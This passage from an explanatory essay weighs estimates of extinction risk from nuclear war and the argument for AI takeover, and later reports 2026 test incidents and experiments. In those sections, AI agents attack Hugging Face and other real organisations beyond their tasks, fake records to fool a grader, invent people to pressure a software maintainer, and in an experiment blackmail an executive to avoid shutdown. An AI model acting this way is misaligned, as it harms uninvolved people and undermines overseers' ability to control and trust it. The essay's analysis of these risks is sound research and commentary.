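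The estimate from past wars is no more reliable. Grilo reports that 102 of his fitted distributions match the data closely, yet they imply yearly extinction risks from zero to 15.7%. When he averaged the 33 best-fitting ones, he found practically no risk, but adding the 34th raised the average to about 6 in a million. Aaron Clauset told him that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that his results could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He later repeated the analysis with deaths between the years 1400 and 2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024).

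So small a number is also hard to trust because the method behind it may be wrong. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Grilo's method is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, their overall estimate must be at least 1 in a million a year, however low the risk is if he is right. Grilo objects that even a complicated process can have a negligible chance of some result, such as a human growing ten metres tall. But we know the range of human height from measuring billions of people, and we have no similar evidence about large nuclear wars because none has happened.

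His figure is therefore much too precise and probably much too low. His broader conclusion that direct extinction is unlikely holds up better, because even the last row of the table implies only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of it over a century.

### The harm that the calculation leaves out

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, agrees with Grilo that nuclear war poses little direct risk of extinction. But he thinks the calculation misses most of the danger to humanity's future, because a war could make other disasters more likely.

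One of his worries is that an all-out war could lead states to use other weapons. A state with a secret biological arsenal might use all of it, just as the war was destroying the laboratories and hospitals needed to fight an epidemic. Grilo asked for evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that leading states have run major biological weapons programmes in the past and that some may exist in secret now. This makes the scenario possible but doesn't show how probable it is.

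Shulman also fears that a war could wreck international cooperation and some of the good features of liberal democracy, which he regards as partly a matter of historical luck. If the war destroyed the main democracies, an authoritarian state might dominate the world, perhaps while people were developing very powerful AI. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the values of the recovered civilisation might matter more than the chance of extinction.

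A damaged world would also be less able to deal with later threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the example of an asteroid that a healthy civilisation could deflect but one recovering from nuclear war could not. Large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, but a recovering civilisation might also struggle with dangers that humans create, which could arrive much sooner.

Grilo replies that other catastrophes have indirect effects too, and that people tend to turn to dangers nobody understands once closer study has lowered their estimates of the original ones. He has a point, since nobody has estimated these effects carefully. They could even be good, as when governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. But a calculation that counts only extinction by famine sets the indirect harms at zero, and poor understanding doesn't justify that. Shulman's scenarios also don't depend on a severe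 nuclear winter, so they would remain possible even if the Los Alamos team turned out to be right about soot.

### How a war could be an existential catastrophe with survivors

For a nuclear war to cost humanity its future without killing everyone, at least one of these things would have to happen:

- The survivors' descendants never rebuild, because something defeats every attempt over an enormous stretch of time.
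- They rebuild, but under a much worse political order that nobody can ever overturn. No government in history has lasted more than a small fraction of the time this would require, so the rulers would need some new means of staying in power.
- The war leaves people too weak or too divided to stop a later catastrophe that they would otherwise have prevented.

Under Greaves's 50% threshold, these outcomes would have to be likely enough for the war to destroy at least half of the future's expected value. Suppose that humanity had an 80% chance of a good future before the war, that all good futures are equally valuable, and that all other futures are worth nothing. The war would have to reduce that chance to 40% or less to meet the threshold. A war that reduced it to 70% would fall well short, but would still destroy an eighth of the future's expected value and kill perhaps billions of people.

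## The argument that humans could lose control of AI

No AI takeover has occurred. Researchers who model nuclear winter can measure how much soot a burning building produces, but nobody can take comparable measurements of a takeover by systems that do not yet exist. The case for fearing a takeover therefore rests on an argument with several steps. Tests and incidents involving present systems provide evidence about some of these steps, and people who reject the conclusion usually reject one particular step.

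### How the argument goes

In outline, it runs like this:

1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and that make and carry out plans.
2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that nobody intended.
3. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so those systems tend to seek both.
4. The safeguards that people rely on fail.
5. The systems gain so much power that people cannot take it back.

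*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an unusually detailed version of the argument. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans using a model of the world; and that model is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He expects strong incentives to build such systems because many valuable tasks seem to require planning, though he allows that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of these tasks instead.

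The agent that went to the coin's old location is a small example of training that produced the wrong goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a more intelligent system would not necessarily recognize such a goal as foolish and drop it. As Kasirzadeh (2024) explains the thesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, an advanced system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess, which more intelligence would not lead to see that winning was right. But he also notes that the thesis covers only what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice.

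The third step is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are, if it stays in operation, keeps those goals unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, either to stop them from switching it off or to use their bodies as material.

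A game of hide and seek shows the incentive on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team a reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, the seekers learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away first. Carlsmith cautions against concluding too much from this, because it is unclear how much planning the agents did and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking the objects.

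Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. For example, an AI system running an electricity grid might wrongly favour one town over another during certain storms. That system would be misaligned and perhaps harmful, but it would not threaten humanity unless it also tried to break into other computers or stop its operators from replacing it. Carlsmith thinks developers could train systems never to consider such plans, but that this would be delicate, because a system would have to ignore useful plans consistently while understanding the world well enough to find them.

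Steven Pinker objects that intelligence doesn't turn every agent into a conqueror, and jokingly cites women as an example of advanced intelligence without this defect. Carlsmith agrees that power-seeking depends on an agent's goals and circumstances as well as its ability to plan. But most people have neither the means to seize great power nor much chance of getting away with it, so their restraint is weak evidence of how an AI system with both would behave.

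Carlsmith argues that a system only has to avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. Developers can help by limiting what the system can do, watching it closely and controlling where it operates. This is one of his main reasons for doubting that the problem will be very hard.

Testing might still miss the danger. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one of the preconditions for a catastrophe is that some systems can tell whether they are in training or in real use. Such a system might behave well until people could no longer correct it. Developers who spend more on safety may also lose business to those who spend less.

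A serious AI failure would not necessarily lead to a takeover. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, which could prompt companies to recall products and governments to ban some systems. People have held back from dangerous technologies before. Accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950 that states would build and use more nuclear weapons than they have. But if AI capabilities grew very fast, people would have little time to learn from early failures.

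### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
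| 3. It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

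In full:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for each premise.

Because the total is a product, halving any one premise halves it, as the table shows for premise 3.

| Change to Carlsmith's original figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 3 halved, from 40% to 20% | 2.6% |
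| Premises 3 and 4 both halved | 1.3% |
| Premises 1 and 2 treated as certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 doubled, from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |

People who change one premise will often want to change others. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than Carlsmith does will probably also expect fewer disasters among the systems that developers deploy, so their total would fall by more than half. Carlsmith wrote in 2021, and anyone who now thinks that such systems are almost certain to arrive before 2070 and that companies will want to deploy them would get about 10%, even if they agree with him about everything else.

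When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Giving every premise a probability of 46% produces the lower figure, and 86% produces the higher one. Neither probability seems absurd for questions this vague. His estimate is therefore best read as a summary of his judgements, and it is not much more reliable than they are.

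Some reviewers think Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to become safe. If safety requires five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance if the others do, the chance of safety is only 33%. People rarely give any single step a probability near 100%, so long chains tend to make their conclusions look unlikely, whether the conclusion is disaster or safety. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

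He calls his total a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his premises were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he also gives reasons to think the total could be too high. His argument describes one very specific future, and such predictions usually turn out wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

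### A sudden takeover

In the older accounts, AI takes power quickly. They often begin with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could build a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) writes that the change to superintelligence might come "before human beings even recognize it is happening".

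Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that either a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days) or a moderate one (months or years) is highly likely. If he is right, the first system to pull ahead might become much more capable than anything that could restrain it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most pessimistic view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to have goals that nobody chose, and to win any conflict with humanity. They argue that engineers can test their methods on weaker systems, but would get no second attempt if those methods failed on a system strong enough to overpower everyone.

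That difficulty is serious, though it is greatest if AI capabilities increase suddenly. If they grow in smaller steps, each system is a better guide to the next, and people can use weaker systems to monitor stronger ones.

### A gradual loss of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose power without any jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Workers earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

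If AI did almost all work better and more cheaply, this arrangement would weaken. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose to competitors that did not. A government that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. People might try to protect themselves by voting, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, since it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

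They describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through government payments or share ownership, but gradually lose their influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that humans would lose power if they were no longer needed. Retired people consume a great deal without working, because the law protects their pensions and they can vote. But the states that enforce those laws still rely on human workers, soldiers and officials, so pensioners are weak evidence of what would happen if states stopped relying on humans.

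Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual path, which she calls the accumulative hypothesis. In it, AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, which interact and weaken societies until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which they never recover. The economy would be close to failure by that point, whereas in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, it might be booming when people lose control of it.

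CISAC's article comparing AI to nuclear winter fits her account. It describes AI as a disruption to global systems with uncertain, cascading effects. Its examples are disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that damage democratic debate. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to indirect harm, which causes most of the deaths in the nuclear-winter models. But those models specify how soot causes cooling and how cooling reduces harvests. People have survived extensive propaganda in the past, and nobody has worked out a comparable chain from disinformation to the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

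*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society that was falling apart might stop making advanced chips or running large data centres, and the harm from AI would then stop growing.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, so it leaves out most of what these gradual accounts describe. Someone who finds those accounts plausible should add some risk to his estimate.

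### Whether intelligence would explode

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion by examining how much growth it requires. Even if the intelligence of AI systems doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need far better evidence than their defenders have offered.

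He points out that fast growth often slows. A famous model from 1960 extended the growth of the human population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. An online *Summary* of his paper adds his point that an algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part, so speeding up the other parts eventually stops helping.

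The chip example can also support the other side. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate despite the fall in productivity, because companies put far more money and labour into research. If AI systems could do the research, their numbers and abilities might grow fast enough to make up for its increasing difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents now do for AI companies.

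The disagreement partly comes down to one ratio. Let T be the time AI capability takes to double once, and let each further doubling take r times as long as the one before. Then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Harder problems raise r, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, while more and better AI researchers lower it. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 0.8, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, take four and a half years. If r is 1.2, they take 26 years. Nobody knows the value of r, and it could change if researchers ran short of chips, electricity or time for experiments.

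It is also unclear what it would mean for intelligence to double. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he cites several writers who doubt it. He asks anyone who claims that the intelligence of AI systems has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years to define intelligence in a way that makes the claim both true and relevant to the conclusion. The word "superintelligence" is similarly unclear, since a system might far exceed humans at mathematics and still be poor at politics.

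Thorstad makes a good case against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one against Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith says he relies less than other writers on very rapid growth, and he defines his systems by whether they outperform people at tasks that bring power, so he doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. A person can therefore reject the explosion and still worry about power-seeking, which is why Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini treat the two as separate arguments in their 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk from AI.

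### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think of AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. They reject the tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", but say their view does not understate its impact (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They argue that after a capability is invented, companies and governments must still learn to use it, which took decades with electricity. During that time, they say, people can keep control by limiting and monitoring what AI systems do.

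*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects might be gradual only at first. A more specific reason to doubt the resemblance comes from Kulveit and colleagues. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide which sums were worth doing, whereas AI may take over that decision too. Kulveit and colleagues also show that slow adoption would not be enough to keep people in control, because the loss of control they describe could itself happen slowly.

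Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that many industries will adopt AI more slowly than enthusiasts expect. But their argument depends on people continuing to insist on control when giving it up is profitable, and that is much harder to predict from the history of electricity.

### Whether intelligence brings enough power

Even a superintelligence would have to act in the physical world. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon has argued that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he also argues that artificial general intelligence will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. If one state used AI to hunt for another's submarines or build a perfect missile defence, he expects the other to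 find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone guarantees victory. It is less relevant to a takeover, because Fearon is discussing whether one state could disarm another. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might gain most of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services, and might never need to defeat a nuclear-armed state.

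Bales raises a different problem in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he asks what else must be true for humans to lose power when AI systems gain it. One side can sometimes gain power without the other losing any. An AI system that acquired a large solar farm in an empty desert would have more power, while people might have as much as before. The argument for takeover therefore depends on either conflict over something both sides need or a system that treats human control itself as an obstacle. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect both, but the amount of conflict would depend on the system's goals.

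### Four ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
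- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each has an obvious difficulty. AI has kept improving so far, competing companies and states would all have to obey a ban, nobody knows how to guarantee what goals a system will have, and oversight would have to keep working for as long as dangerous systems existed.

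But humanity needs only one of them to succeed. If each had a 50% chance of working after the others had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. At 80% each it would be less than 0.2%, and at 20% each it would be 41%. A shared cause of failure, such as intense competition between states, could make both a ban and careful oversight less likely to work.

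## What AI systems have done in tests and in real use

Until the summer of 2026, the case for expecting an AI takeover was based mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. Then two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations that no human had chosen as targets. All of these attacks began during tests of the agents' hacking skill. Testers switch off some of the usual safeguards in these tests so that the results reflect a model's full abilities.

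### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to fetch a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the behavior of a group of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents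 ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The trouble started with exercises that may have had no permitted solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found the right answers another way. But they assumed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

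METR concludes that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. But OpenAI had no grader that checked for cheating, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

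Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been manipulative. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some ruined their own chances at an exercise so that they could gather information for the others. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, which seem to have been small tests of a way to mislead the grader. METR found little sign of agents trying to hide from people.

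Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and the next day linked it to the break-in. OpenAI had received earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to discover agents doing the same in an earlier round of ExploitGym, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop.

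METR's findings about motives are less certain than its count of messages, which comes from stored files. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR used AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had misled it.

### Two more disclosures

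OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

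The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It published the software, and 15 real computers ran it. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three incidents are too few to be confident.

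The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

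| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs reviewed | 122 runs |
| Unsanctioned activity | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack | 6 runs, 3 organisations | 10 runs, 19 actions |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Who noticed the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, within about three days |

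These counts do not give a general rate of misbehaviour, because the tests gave the models very different opportunities to misbehave. Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500 and AISI's is one in 12. Rates also differed between models within AISI's test, where Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

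### Experiments, and models that recognise a test

Researchers can learn more about causes by changing one condition at a time in experiments. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often models would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

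Researchers then told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested AI models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of test runs. After the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

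A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so tests can make it look safer than it is. A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's incidents, where it took actions that it had described in its reasoning as unacceptable outside a test. AISI could not determine when its agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

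After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym exercises again, this time with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its public products. In some comparisons, the models' tendency to break into computer systems outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and comes from a company with an interest in it, but it suggests that the instructions and software greatly affect how models behave. It is less reassuring when the number of agents is very large. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July hundreds of agents joined in after a single agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face.

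### Badly set-up tests or misaligned models

Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, according to the legal news service Out-Law. This is unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

A better sceptical argument is that people set up the tests badly and the models did roughly what they were told to do. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It had told its models to attack and that nothing they could reach was real, and it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. This argument explains the research model's behaviour well and Mythos 5's fairly well. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

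OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But bad set-up can explain only how the agents got the opportunity to attack, not why so many used it. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness, and many wrote that they were breaking this rule. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly tampered with systems outside their tasks as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. AISI also found that faulty instructions were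 only part of the explanation, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Sceptics can accept all this and still say that the agents were only pursuing a high score, which seems to me the best reading of the evidence. Those who fear a takeover answer that an ordinary goal is enough to cause one if people stand in its way. The Hugging Face attack supports them on that point, because hundreds of agents attacked a company to pass an exam. However, that goal normally ends with the exam, and a system would need a much longer-lasting one to try to take over the world.

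### How much of a takeover the incidents resemble

The incidents are strong evidence that safeguards can fail and that AI systems can act outside their instructions, in large numbers and against real targets. They are also some evidence of instrumental convergence, because 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in getting passwords or shared computing systems.

There is much less evidence of lasting goals. Some agents passed their notes to others before their own runs ended, so the project continued without them, but its purpose was still to cheat on the exercises. None of the three investigations reported an agent that aimed to take power over people. The agents also could not keep the access they had gained. When Hugging Face cut them off, one agent assumed the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

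OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing until days after the attack had ended. It was later able to deactivate the research model that had led the attack, so it had not lost control in the strict sense used by the *International AI Safety Report*. None of the incidents involved a step towards killing large numbers of people. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

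### Compared with nuclear near misses

In these incidents, as in the false alarms and crises of the nuclear age, safeguards failed but catastrophe did not follow, sometimes because one person was suspicious. Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning in 1983, and the volunteer in AISI's case doubted a stranger's code. AISI says that the margin in several of its cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

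But Petrov's superiors had thousands of working missiles and crews trained to launch them, so one order could have destroyed cities in ways that scientists already understood. The attack on Hugging Face would not have become a takeover through any single order or discovery, because the agents would have needed goals that outlasted the test, a way to hide from people looking for them, control of things that people cannot do without, and the ability to keep all of these.

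This makes it much harder to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a count of incidents. If each of those four further steps had a 10% chance of following from the one before, one incident in 10,000 would lead to a takeover. At 50% each, one in 16 would. Nobody has observed any of the four steps, so the incidents provide little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

In other respects AI incidents are the better evidence. OpenAI could repeat its exercises under new conditions, but nobody can rerun the 1983 false alarm with a different officer on duty. AI incidents may also be much more common than the known ones suggest, since Anthropic found its own only when it looked for them. And AI systems are changing quickly. Each new generation of models might be able to take steps that the agents of July 2026 could not, while how easily a false alarm could lead to nuclear war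 depends mostly on weapons and procedures that have existed for decades.

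## Why wars between states stop, and whether a conflict with AI would

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to bargain, because their goal ended with the test. A more capable system with lasting goals might come into conflict with people over resources, or over whether they could switch it off. States often have conflicts like this, but they settle most of them without fighting, and when they do fight, they usually stop long before one side has wiped out the other. Political scientists have a fairly good explanation for this restraint, but it depends on features of states that AI systems may lack.

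### The bargaining range

War destroys lives and property, so two states that could foresee the outcome would both do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, concludes that an explanation of a war must show why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred to fighting, not only that each expected to gain from war.

Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A does better under any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B under any that leaves it more than 30. Any share for A between 50 and 70 therefore keeps the peace. If p is A's percentage chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the costs to each side, both prefer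 peace whenever

p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

Political scientists call the set of settlements that both sides would prefer to war the bargaining range. It is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If each side would lose more in a nuclear war than it could hope to win, either would do better to give up everything in dispute than to fight. That helps explain why nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war, though it may also tempt each to demand too much, believing the other must give way. The model leaves out wars that begin by mistake, as one might have after the false alarm of 1983.

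Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling with its survival and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks few disputes are indivisible. Princes used to buy and sell land, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

### How bargaining fails

Peace is possible only if the least A will accept and the least B will accept add up to no more than 100. The table shows three ways the total can exceed 100, with each side still losing 10 by fighting.

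| Situation | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree that A has a 60% chance | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A believes it would win with 80% probability, B believes it would win with 60% | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| A's chance will soon rise from 60% to 95% | 85, once it is stronger | 30, by fighting now | 115 |
| Whoever attacks first gains 15 points: A wins 75% of the time if it attacks and 45% if B does | 65 | 45 | 110 |

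Two states that disagree about their strength could in principle compare what they know and correct their estimates. Fearon argues that they often don't because each gains by misleading the other. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and largely discounted the warning. A state can make a threat more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can also bring war closer.

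Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Just telling the Russians about the improvement would not have persuaded them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

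When power is shifting, two sides can agree about their strength and still fight. In the example, A will accept no less than 85 once it is stronger, which would leave B with at most 15, so B prefers to fight now for 30. A would like to promise B a better deal, but nobody could make it keep the promise. B may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because, according to Fearon, a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger.

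The rising side, A, can still try to put off war by making concessions now. Suppose the disputed territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and each side would lose a tenth of whatever remains if they fought at any point. Fighting now is worth 300 to B. Once A is stronger, B could expect only 15 a year from fighting, so A need concede no more than that. If A becomes stronger after one year, even handing B everything for that year leaves B with at most 100 + 9 × 15 = 235, so B fights. If A needs two years, B can get up to 200 + 8 × 15 = 320, and peace is possible. A faster shift in power therefore makes war harder to avoid, because A has less time to make concessions.

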